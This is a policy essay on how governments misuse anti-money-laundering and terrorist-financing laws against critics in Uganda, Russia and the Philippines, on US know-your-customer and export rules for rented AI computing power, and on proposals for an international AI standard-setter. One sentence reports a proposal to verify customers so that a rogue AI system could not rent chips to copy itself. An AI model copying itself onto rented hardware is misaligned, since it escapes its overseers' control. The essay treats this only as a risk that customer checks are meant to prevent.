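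The FATF rarely responds in public, but in June 2021 it wrote that it was monitoring Uganda's oversight of non-profits and urged the government to follow the risk-based approach. The same statement asked Uganda to investigate and prosecute terrorist financing "commensurate with Uganda's TF risk profile", a condition missing from the Philippine plan of the same day. Critics believe the Ugandan government used its action plan as cover. Nobody has produced a Ugandan equivalent of the Philippine memorandum, and the election, which was a few weeks away when the government acted, is a sufficient motive.

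### Russia: the opposition's accounts and the FATF's suspension

Russia's financial intelligence unit publishes a list of terrorists and extremists, and banks must freeze the accounts of everyone on it. Investigators can have a person listed before any trial, as soon as he becomes a suspect in certain crimes. He may then withdraw 10,000 roubles a month, a little over $100, for himself and the same for each dependant. The list serves a legitimate purpose under the FATF's standards on terrorist financing, but it also covers extremism, a much vaguer offence that does not appear in those standards.

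In August 2019 Russian investigators opened a case against the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had set up to expose officials' hidden wealth. They accused its staff of laundering about a billion roubles (then some $15 million), and courts froze more than a hundred accounts belonging to the foundation, its regional offices and its employees. The foundation said the money came from small public donations. In June 2021, while the laundering case was still unresolved, a Moscow court banned the foundation as extremist. Russia added Navalny to its list of terrorists and extremists in January 2022, when he was already in prison, and he died there in February 2024. Donors to the foundation now risk prosecution for financing extremism.

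The FATF's assessors visited Russia in March 2019, so their report, which gave the country good ratings, could not have covered the laundering case. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, citing the war against Ukraine and calling Russia's actions a gross violation of the members' commitment to international cooperation and mutual respect. It did not cite the treatment of Navalny's supporters. The suspension was still in force two years later (Van Campenhout, 2025, *The FATF global financial crime watchdog removes Philippines from ‘grey’ list*). Russia is barred from meetings but must still apply the standards, so Russian banks still have to freeze the accounts of listed terrorists.

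### What makes the laws easy to misuse

Stephen Reimer of RUSI, who wrote a guide to the problem for civil-society groups, distinguishes five kinds of abuse. The four that appear in these cases are fishing for intelligence in bank records, freezing accounts for strategic reasons, prosecuting organisations, and jailing people before trial. The fifth is pursuing exiles abroad. All five use powers that the FATF asks countries to have, and several features of the laws make them attractive for use against critics.

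First, the laws are broad. Human Rights Watch calls the definition of terrorism in the Philippines' 2020 act overbroad, and India's act covers conduct likely to threaten the country's "economic security". Financing offences are broader still. Cumpio was convicted under Section 8(ii) of the Philippine financing law, which, as quoted in Daily Guardian's *Cumpio, Domequil convicted of terrorism financing despite prior CA ruling*, criminalises making "any property or funds" available to a designated person or organisation, so even giving a bag of rice would be an offence.

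So these cases depend heavily on whether, and when, the state listed the recipient. In February 2026 the judge who had just convicted Cumpio dismissed three similar charges against Jazmin Jerusalem, the head of an aid organisation. Gabieta reports in *Tacloban court junks terror funding rap vs NGO exec* that the alleged gifts dated from 2013 to 2016, before the government had officially published its designation of the rebels. President Duterte's proclamation came in December 2017, so the same gifts in 2018 could have led to a prison sentence.

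Freezing an organisation's accounts hurts it even without a conviction. The Anti-Money Laundering Council froze CERNET's accounts in 2023, while prosecutors were still deciding whether to charge it. The freeze affected 70 per cent of its work, according to its lawyer, and cut off support to more than 200 local groups. The accounts were still frozen after CERNET won in court. A government that wants to stop such an organisation may therefore largely succeed even if it loses the trial. PCIJ (2025) counts 17 Philippine non-profits with frozen accounts, and 166 people whom the state had charged or designated under the two terrorism laws.

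A freeze is hard to fight when its targets do not know about it. On 7 June 2023 the Philippine Anti-Terrorism Council designated four leaders of the Cordillera Peoples Alliance, a registered group that campaigns for indigenous land rights. They learned of it on 10 July, when staff at a bank in Baguio told a colleague who was there on routine business that the account was frozen. The freeze also covered relatives' accounts, according to *Cordillera People’s Alliance leaders ask Court of Appeals to remove terrorist tag* (2026).

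The four went to court, where the council's former director described several stages of internal review. According to their brief, he could not say when the council had deliberated, how often it had met or what evidence it had considered. The court upheld the designation in April 2026, presuming that the officials had done their duty. Daily Tribune's *Cordillera activists ask CA to void terrorist designation* (2026) reports that one of the four, Sarah Abellon-Alikes, had meanwhile been acquitted in a separate financing case. The four appealed in September 2026.

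The rule against tipping off suspects also stops a bank from telling a journalist that the state has asked for her statements. In Serbia, the targets learned of the request only because somebody leaked it. The need to stop a suspect from moving his money justifies secrecy until the bank has frozen the account, but not for weeks afterwards.

The last feature comes from the evaluations, which can give prosecutors an incentive to choose quick cases. Suppose a prosecutor has six weeks to show progress. Pursuing a network that sends money to bomb-makers would take two years and require bank records from three countries. Charging the staff of an aid organisation on the sworn statement of one former rebel would raise his total in time, and a staff of eight may add eight defendants. Reimer describes the same incentive, and told PCIJ that a high number of prosecutions is not necessarily a sign of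 an effective system.

The FATF's usual wording offers some protection against this misuse. In its February 2025 grey-list statement, the FATF asks Kenya to increase prosecutions "in line with risks", and other countries' plans contain similar phrases. This gives assessors grounds to question a country that charges aid workers while bomb-makers are active there. The protection is weaker when the government writes the risk assessment itself and identifies aid workers as the risk.

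### Would these governments have used other laws?

Defenders of the FATF can argue that such governments would have gone after their critics anyway, and some of the critics say much the same. Ephraim Cortez, a Philippine lawyer who represents several of the accused, called the financing charges "an old dog with a new collar" because the authorities had previously used charges of subversion and illegal possession of firearms. Reimer considers it "hard to determine" whether the Philippine government wanted to suppress civil society, satisfy the FATF, or both.

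The record supports the reply on the choice of targets. All five governments were in conflict with these people or groups before using financial powers against them. Most also had other means of acting against them. Russia eventually shut down Navalny's foundation under its extremism law, and India could have relied on its foreign-funding act. Uganda's regulator of non-profits ordered 54 organisations to stop work in August 2021 without accusing them of financing terrorists.

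Cumpio's case comes closest to a direct test of what the financing law added, because the state tried an older type of charge first. The weapons charges kept her in jail but ended in acquittal, and she was convicted on the financing charge. The Straits Times' *Philippine journalist found guilty of terror financing* describes the weapons charge as the lesser one, while financing carried up to 40 years. Without the financing law she might still be in custody, since prosecutors had also accused her of murder over a 2019 ambush. But they would have had to prove a killing, which requires more evidence than testimony about an envelope of cash.

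Serbia's request would also have been difficult to make under another law, because police in an ordinary criminal investigation need to suspect a crime, and normally need a judge's approval, to search one reporter's bank records. The financial intelligence unit could ask about 57 targets in one letter.

The Philippine figures are the best available evidence that pressure from the FATF, as distinct from the laws themselves, increased the number of cases. Cases more than quadrupled in the year before the deadline, although the financing law had existed since 2012 and the rebels for much longer, and officials themselves attributed the increase to the FATF. The pressure was not the only cause, since financing cases had begun to rise in 2019, two years before the listing, and Human Rights Watch found that the authorities were still filing new ones against activists after the country left the list.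 However, the FATF's next review of the Philippines is due in 2027, so prosecutors still have a reason to keep the numbers up.

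## Since 2021: proposals to identify the customers of AI computing power

Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to extend know-your-customer duties to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power for training or running AI models. At first it wanted to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, then to learn about foreign customers who trained large AI models. Now it mainly wants to deny Chinese companies access to advanced American chips.

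### Why governments look at computing power

Training a highly capable AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Few developers own that many, so most rent them from a small number of large companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A government can supervise those companies far more easily than it can supervise everyone who writes AI software.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers already record how many hours each customer uses each chip, because they charge by the hour. Providers can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot get a chip back once it has been exported.

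Renting chips can also be a way round export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet if they were in another country. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises a case that the Wall Street Journal uncovered. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly rented servers in Indonesia containing about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips, in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

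### Egan and Heim's proposal

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, researchers at Harvard and the Centre for the Governance of AI, published the first full plan for customer checks on advanced AI computing in 2023, after Microsoft had called for such checks. They proposed checking only customers who used more than a set amount of computing power. Only a handful of models would have met their suggested initial threshold, the amount used to train GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model and had cost an estimated $50 million to train.

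The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry. It might lower the threshold if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks. Providers would receive a warning when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the full threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

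Most of the duties have a close equivalent in banking:

| What banks do | What compute providers would do |
|---|---|
| Identify customers and the people who ultimately own them | The same, with a list of directors and senior managers |
| Ask what an account is for | Ask in general terms what the computing power is for |
| Watch for payments that do not fit the customer's profile | Watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose |
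| Report suspicions to the financial intelligence unit | Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government |
| Look for customers who split up cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit | Look for customers who split a project into smaller ones or use several providers |

Banks report money they suspect is linked to a crime, but training a large AI model is not a crime, so Egan and Heim's high-risk profile relies on other signs. These include unclear funding, strong links to a "country of concern", and a place on the Entity List, the American register of foreign companies that face special export restrictions. A customer from a country on the FATF's black list could also match the profile. A customer that ordered far more computing power than the leading models needed could match it too, even if its owners and funding raised no suspicion.

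Egan and Heim also wanted providers to make sure that each customer was a real legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not rent chips to copy itself.

Under their plan, providers would not look at a customer's code or data. The plan dealt with training and left the computing power used to run finished models for later. It would miss small specialised models, although some of these already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers because it would push those customers towards other suppliers, and proposed that companies on the Entity List should need a licence to rent amounts above the threshold.

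It would still be hard to check what a customer was doing. Training a model and running one can both take a lot of computing power, and some providers sell services that technically prevent them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at chip-hours and at how the chips are connected, because both tend to differ with the purpose. To catch customers who split their orders among several providers, the providers would have to share information, which American competition law may restrict.

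Egan and Heim also drew a lesson about enforcement from the banks. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim therefore wanted a new unit in the Department of Commerce with the expertise to supervise providers and a willingness to fine them.

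They expected the costs to be low because few companies would be involved. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, but they have to check everyone who opens an account. This difference would last only while the threshold for checking computing customers stayed high.

The plan also depended on other countries, since customers who disliked the checks could rent computing power abroad. Egan and Heim wanted the United States to begin with diplomacy, particularly in Europe, which had about a quarter of the world's data centres, and in Japan. In the longer term they envisaged an intergovernmental body like the FATF.

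### What a threshold means in chips and dollars

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its number of operations, which are simple calculations such as one multiplication. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA with more than 10²³.

At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million hours, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²³ operations would need a thousandth of that time. The table uses an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, though prices vary with the chip and the contract. Each extra dollar an hour would add about $69 million to the cost of the larger run and $69,000 to that of the smaller one.

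| | 10²⁶ operations | 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | About 69 million | About 69,000 |
| Example | 30,000 chips for 96 days | 100 chips for 29 days |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | About $139 million | About $139,000 |
| Who could reach it | Leading AI companies and a few well-funded rivals | Many start-ups, drug companies and university laboratories |

A provider's sales staff will probably already know any customer above the higher threshold, because an order for 30,000 chips is too large to place with a credit card. The lower threshold might require the provider to collect the home addresses of the owners of a biotechnology firm with a dozen employees.

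The price of reaching a fixed threshold also falls as chips improve. If a new chip does four times as much useful work for the same rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $35 million.

Providers cannot easily tell how much of a customer's use belongs to one model. Egan and Heim note that trial runs and corrections can bring total computing use to two to four times that of the final training run. A provider that counted every chip-hour might therefore apply a threshold of 10²⁶ to a developer whose finished model used a quarter of that.

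### From foreign hackers to AI training

American policy began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for cyberattacks. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order did not distinguish between a customer who rented thousands of AI chips and one who rented a single ordinary server.

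Under Biden's order of 30 October 2023, cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The order's legal basis was still the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023).

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, combined the two purposes in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to set up programmes to identify customers, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains.

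The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that it was unclear which services the proposal covered or what a provider had to do to comply with its "risk-based" standard. Banks have the same difficulty with the FATF's risk-based approach. The technology think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

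In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen took a position between the government and its critics. They called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but wanted the Bureau to delay the reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. This was sensible, because a foreign developer who wanted to avoid being reported could otherwise rent from a provider in another country.

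The proposal seems to have stalled. Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. His own 2021 order remained, but a tracking site's copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal still showed no final rule in February 2026.

### Customer checks as export control

The duty that did become law has a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

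Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Data centres that already have the chips also need a licence if they start serving such customers on that scale. Those that were doing so before the rule took effect have 90 days to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

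The rule measures computing power by capacity, not by total operations. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a figure based on a chip's speed. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to exceed it. INF Tech's servers in Indonesia would have exceeded it almost sevenfold.

Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 800 H100s to a design firm in Singapore and wants to buy more chips. The chip seller has to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies or individuals own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Here the checks show that the design firm's parent is in Shenzhen, so the sale needs a licence.

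If the design firm rented only 700 chips, it would stay below the limit. It could also rent 400 from the Osaka company and 400 from an unconnected competitor. The Bureau adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work as a unified whole. These two do not, so neither would seem to exceed the limit unless it had other Chinese customers. Bank customers use the same trick when they split up cash deposits. The drawback is that developers prefer to train a large model on closely connected chips.

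At the chip speed assumed earlier, 758 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but less than four days to perform 10²³. The export rule therefore covers far smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, but only if they are Chinese. An American, French or Indian developer can rent a hundred times as many chips without being covered, unless it trains or runs models for a Chinese company.

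The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, as the National Law Review notes, because chips installed there have not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers identify their foreign customers. Without it, the design firm could rent the same 800 chips in Virginia, and the new rule would not apply.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It now says that such rentals have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given the Bureau the authority for every part of the rule, and points out that the Bureau had supported a bill to expand its powers.

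The Bureau has also said it will look for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. Unlike an FATF listing, such a penalty depends on a single government's judgement.

### The position in December 2026

The Remote Access Security Act, which the Bureau had supported, would let the Bureau control the use of chips over a network as it controls their export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has not passed it, but another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, now contains similar language. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the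 annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Order of January 2021 | Tells the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Never carried out by a final rule, as far as records of February 2026 show |
| Order of October 2023 | Added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models | Revoked in January 2025 |
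| Export rule of November 2026 | Requires checks on the customers of foreign data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would give the Bureau clear authority over rented computing power | Passed the House on 12 January 2026, still before the Senate on 17 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad | Cleared for the defence bill on 3 December 2026, not yet law |
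| Chip Security Act | Would require exported chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard | Cleared for the defence bill on 3 December 2026, not yet law |

Tracking the location of chips would help to find smuggled ones, but it would not show who is using a chip. For example, it would have correctly shown that INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia.

Nvidia has also told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. On 30 November it said that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its chips. Nvidia's 50 per cent limit is much looser than the new rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding Nvidia's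 limit, although the Bureau requires a licence for 758 or more.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but it places the resulting duties on the developer, not on the company that rented out the chips. According to Egan and Heim, the British government was considering in 2023 how measuring computing power might help it govern AI, but was wary of burdening businesses. The American export rule applies to covered chips in any foreign country, so data centres in Frankfurt and London now have to know whether their large customers have a Chinese parent company, whatever their own governments decide.

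## Whether identity checks on computing power would widen, and what an international standard-setter would change

American plans for identity checks on computing power have already changed purpose twice, and officials announced each change. It is harder to predict whether compute KYC, a duty on compute providers to identify customers and report some of them, would spread to small customers and to purposes unrelated to AI.

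### Function creep and open extension

Suppose a company installs door cards to keep burglars out, and a manager later uses the records to see which employees come in late. Scholars call this function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like a little more of the same, so nobody notices when the system's purpose changes, and people who would have objected never get a debate. The term is pejorative, and Koops thinks people who use it are also calling for that debate.

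An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that such definitions treat creep as an exception. Organisations value these systems partly because the systems can take on new functions, and the risk exists as soon as anyone holds the data. On this view, the employees should have expected the manager to look at the door records.

Most expansions of the FATF's mandate were not creep in Koops's sense. Its members announced the extension to terrorist financing and consulted the public about tax crimes. The optional database of large cash transactions fits the definition better, because its permitted uses grew in 1996 even though the FATF did not change the clause about them.

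*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) describes a different process, in which a power keeps its purpose but loses its limits, usually because someone argues that the limits make it ineffective. Britain's 2024 decision to follow the FATF's lists automatically had a similar effect. The checks served the same purpose as before, but Parliament no longer voted on each change to the list.

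A safeguard that forces a public decision can therefore prevent creep, but it will not stop an extension that most of the legislature wants.

### Six conditions that helped the FATF's mandate widen

The FATF's history suggests six conditions that made widening easier. They come from one institution, so it is impossible to say which were necessary.

| Condition | In the FATF's case | For compute KYC |
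|---|---|---|
| A reporting system that serves any purpose | Banks could report suspected fraud in the same way as drug money | Holds in part: names and owners are useful to any agency, but providers do not see what customers compute |
| Text that invites extension | The 1990 Recommendations asked governments to consider other serious crimes | Holds |
| A sudden shock | The FATF took on terrorist financing seven weeks after the 2001 attacks | Unknown |
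| Public lists | Listed countries changed their laws quickly | Fails so far: no official list of countries exists |
| Weak legislative scrutiny | Some parliaments had little time or no power to amend | Holds in part: officials write most of the rules, but Congress is voting on some |
| A mandate without end | Open-ended since 2019 | Holds in practice: the 2021 order rests on an emergency that presidents keep renewing |

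Egan and Heim designed the leading proposal to be extended, calling customer checks a "flexible foundation" for later rules. For example, if the government made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, a provider could refuse to serve a customer that had not met them. This is sensible, since it avoids building a second system for the next rule, but it also makes that rule easy for the government to add.

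The effect of a shock cannot be tested in advance, but a terrorist attack using a small AI model would probably widen the checks more than one using a large model. If terrorists used a large model, governments would probably enforce the existing checks more strictly. Checks confined to the largest customers would miss a small biological model that cost $139,000 to train, so an attack using one would give governments a strong reason to lower the threshold a thousandfold.

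Legislative scrutiny of compute KYC has been uneven. Egan and Heim wanted the president to introduce the scheme by executive order, perhaps building on the 2021 order. The Commerce Department, however, had to ask for public comments on its proposal, so opponents could object before any rule took effect. Comments were due by 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). FATF delegates do not face an equivalent procedure each time they meet.

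### Who else would want the records

The department also requested comments on the proposed rule, which was about cyberattacks and AI. Copyright holders asked it to include companies that register domain names, according to RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024), which relays a report by the news site TorrentFreak. Ideally, they wanted these companies to take down pirate sites as well.

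Other agencies could also use the customer records. A sanctions office could compare customers with its lists. A tax office could look for a company that reports no business in the country but rents $3 million worth of chips there. The Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry, predicts in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* that governments will order providers with large amounts of customer data to hand it over, and that hackers will try to steal it. *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), a letter from the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, calls the proposal a threat to online free speech. These are predictions about a rule that never took effect, but tax authorities did come to use the records that banks had collected to catch money launderers.

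The checks could also reach more customers without any new decision. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, a developer that uses an eighth of the threshold today would reach it after three doublings, or eighteen months to three years. They accepted that a growing number of developers would therefore need checks.

### What would hold widening back

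Banks check the identity of almost every adult in a rich country, while a compute provider applying Egan and Heim's initial threshold would check only a handful of customers, all of which have lawyers. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more, so lowering it slightly would add few customers. A tax inspector looking for undeclared income would learn little from such a short list.

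This is the best argument against expecting compute KYC to widen as the FATF's mandate did, but it depends on keeping the threshold high. Egan and Heim also proposed combining their plan with the 2021 order, which would weaken the argument. Their tiered system would apply "light touch" identity checks to all customers and full checks only above the threshold. The lower tier could cover a student who rents one chip for an afternoon.

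Because there are few providers, the burden of identity checks falls on few companies, but a government could also obtain the records of most large customers by writing to five of them.

Compute KYC also has no list of predicate offences. A compute provider has no general duty to look for the proceeds or signs of crime, so a new criminal law would not change its work as it can change a bank's. Under Egan and Heim's plan, however, the government could add to the "high-risk" profile, which could have much the same effect and might not require a vote.

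Commercial resistance has been stronger than it was at the FATF's creation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective against large-scale abuse, and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. The i2Coalition and other trade associations sent a letter asking the Commerce Department to reconsider its proposal. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). They would have had to build a checking system even if none of their customers ever trained a large model.

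The proposal then stalled, although the change of president may have mattered more than the letters. Such resistance is also strongest before the system exists. Once a provider has paid for identity checks, using the same records for another purpose costs it little, so it has less reason to object on its customers' behalf. Banks unsuccessfully opposed the inclusion of tax crimes in 1998 and again in 2010.

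### Why chemical-weapons inspection stayed closer to its purpose

Some international inspection systems have kept to their original aim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons for AI from both the FATF and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has inspected factories and weapons stores under a treaty since 1997. The organisation's members have expanded its work, for instance by adding novichok nerve agents to the treaty's lists in 2019 and by letting it identify those responsible for chemical attacks, but both changes still concerned chemical weapons.

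One reason is that a ratified treaty sets the aim, and a single member can block an amendment at the conference that considers it. But a treaty is not enough by itself, because the international bodies for shipping and aviation also rest on treaties, and both have expanded from safety into security and pollution.

The kind of information collected probably matters more. Chemical inspectors measure stocks of substances and compare them with what a factory has declared. A record of 40 tonnes of a solvent ingredient doesn't help police find out who funds an opposition newspaper. Customer checks produce names, addresses and owners, which are useful to almost any part of a government.

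Some proposals for AI resemble chemical inspection in this respect, because they count chips or measure their use without recording who the customers are. Governments would find such a system harder to use against critics. They also couldn't use it to detect a Chinese company renting the chips, and detecting that is now the main purpose of the American rule.

### Proposals for an international AI standard-setter

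*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for an international AI body like the FATF. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum standards, review each country's laws, and check whether its regulators achieve results, much as the FATF does in its mutual evaluations.

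Their example of a standard has three licences. AI companies would need one licence to train models on a large scale and another for each model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. These data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers, account for the chips they buy, and report customers who train powerful models or use them for high-risk purposes. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ operations cost about $1.4 million, a hundredth of the cost at the threshold in President Biden's order. The checks would therefore cover many more customers than Egan and Heim's.

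Countries would enforce the standard through trade. They would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and they could stop selling chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to impose these restrictions to be certified itself. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, but under this plan the punishment would be automatic unless somebody found the will to prevent it.

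In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack present the FATF's black and grey lists as its version of certification. But a country that the FATF has not listed can trade as usual, while under their plan a country would start outside the system and stay there until it passed certification. They say a few major players could be enough to begin, so the founders might exclude most of the world at first.

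Other proposals differ in how much power they give the international body:

| Proposal | What the body would do | What could happen to a country outside it or below its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Share information and align standards | The United States could withhold chips, though they prefer persuasion |
| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) | Set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor them | Future rules might limit its access to powerful AI |
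| Trager and colleagues | Certify each country's regulation | Loses access to chips and some export markets |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2023) | Receive reports of computing use directly from the hardware and agree binding limits | Loses access to advanced hardware |

The last of these is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency instead of the FATF. Its founding members would negotiate an agreement whose limits on computing would become law in each country that signed.

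*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades countries unofficially, sorting their AI governance into five tiers, from S down to D. On AI agents, for example, the top tier requires specific rules, limits on permissions, human oversight, traceable behaviour and evidence of regulatory action. Its assessors rely on public searches, so a government that publishes good rules may do better than one that enforces unpublished ones. The FATF's early evaluations were similarly biased towards rules on paper. Nobody has to act on these grades, but the FATF also had no power to order anyone to act on its first list.

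An international body would therefore supply the condition that compute KYC now lacks, a public list. It might also weaken scrutiny, because national parliaments would receive a text that other governments had already agreed. Trager and colleagues saw some of this danger, and want a board that represents countries with and without advanced AI and prevents the use of the organisation for "political ends outside of its mandate". But they expect their system to cover harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety, so its mandate would be broad from the start.

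### A compute grey list and a country with one data centre

In a hypothetical country, the only large data centre has 1,200 advanced chips, which a university, a weather service and some start-ups rent. The country has no AI licensing law because its parliament has been busy with a drought, and the international body puts it on a public list.

If the list worked like the FATF's grey list, foreign chip sellers would only have to take it into account. Many would still ask for more paperwork or a higher price, since a customer that buys 300 chips a year is not worth a dispute with a regulator. The start-ups could try to rent chips in Frankfurt, but the provider there might treat every customer from a listed country as high-risk.

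Under Trager and colleagues' stricter plan, chip sales could stop altogether. If chips last four years and the data centre normally replaces a quarter of them each year, it would have 900 after one year and none after four. It would fall below the 1,000-chip licensing limit in the first year, but the country would still be uncertified. The country's exporters could also suffer. For example, a textile firm that used a local AI service to design its patterns might lose foreign customers, although customs officers cannot tell from the fabric which model designed it.

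Whether this would make anyone safer depends on the threshold. At the chip speed used for the earlier estimates, 1,200 chips would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so at that threshold the data centre poses almost no risk. But they could perform 10²⁴ operations in 24 days, so a body that used the lower threshold would have reason to care about this country and dozens like it.

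Trager and colleagues offer small states an option that the FATF does not. At a government's request, their proposed international organisation would monitor companies on its behalf, and the state would only have to impose penalties. This would spare the country the cost of training its own inspectors. It would also give foreign inspectors access to the country's only advanced data centre, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that some governments may try to use monitoring to learn technical secrets.

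### What a government could do with customer records

Egan and Heim suggest that the file on a customer include each owner's full name and aliases, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would also include the stated purpose of the work and the amount of computing power used.

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 hours of leaked recordings from a ministry and rents a chip to transcribe them. If the chip transcribes 50 hours of audio in an hour, the job takes 200 chip-hours and costs $400. That is far below any threshold proposed for full checks, so if a high threshold were the only rule, the provider would not need to know who the customer was.

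If providers ran light identity checks on everybody, the editor's provider would have her or his name and the rental dates. When the story appeared, the government could ask providers for the names of all customers who had rented a similar amount of computing power in the previous month and compare them with a list of journalists. Serbia made a comparable request for its critics' bank records. Computing records would reveal less than bank records, which can also show who donates to the newspaper.

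The government might also be able to stop the work. Egan and Heim want regulators to be able to order providers to suspend customers who violate the scheme. Regulators need this power because a fine is of little use if a dangerous training run ends next week. But a dishonest regulator could accuse a critic of making a false statement on a form and cut off their service, much as authorities in the Philippines froze an aid organisation's accounts while prosecutors decided whether to charge it.

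### Which safeguards would have made a difference

de Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?*, considers function creep almost impossible to prevent and expects democratic control and other checks to help only partly. The FATF's record broadly agrees, but some safeguards would have done more than others:

| Safeguard | Did the FATF have it? | Would it have stopped a known widening? |
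|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit in statute | No | Not the 2001 extension, but it could have forced a separate decision on the cash database in 1996 |
| Floor under the threshold | No, its standards mostly set the least a country must do | It could have spared small Turkish associations, if parliament had kept it |
| Expiry date | Until 2019 | No, ministers renewed every term |
| Ban on secondary use | No | Yes, Italy's use of laundering records for tax, until someone repealed the ban |
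| Independent audit | In part, through mutual evaluations | No, but it exposed the excesses of the Turkish law |
| Courts | Only national and European ones | Yes, Canada's rules for lawyers |

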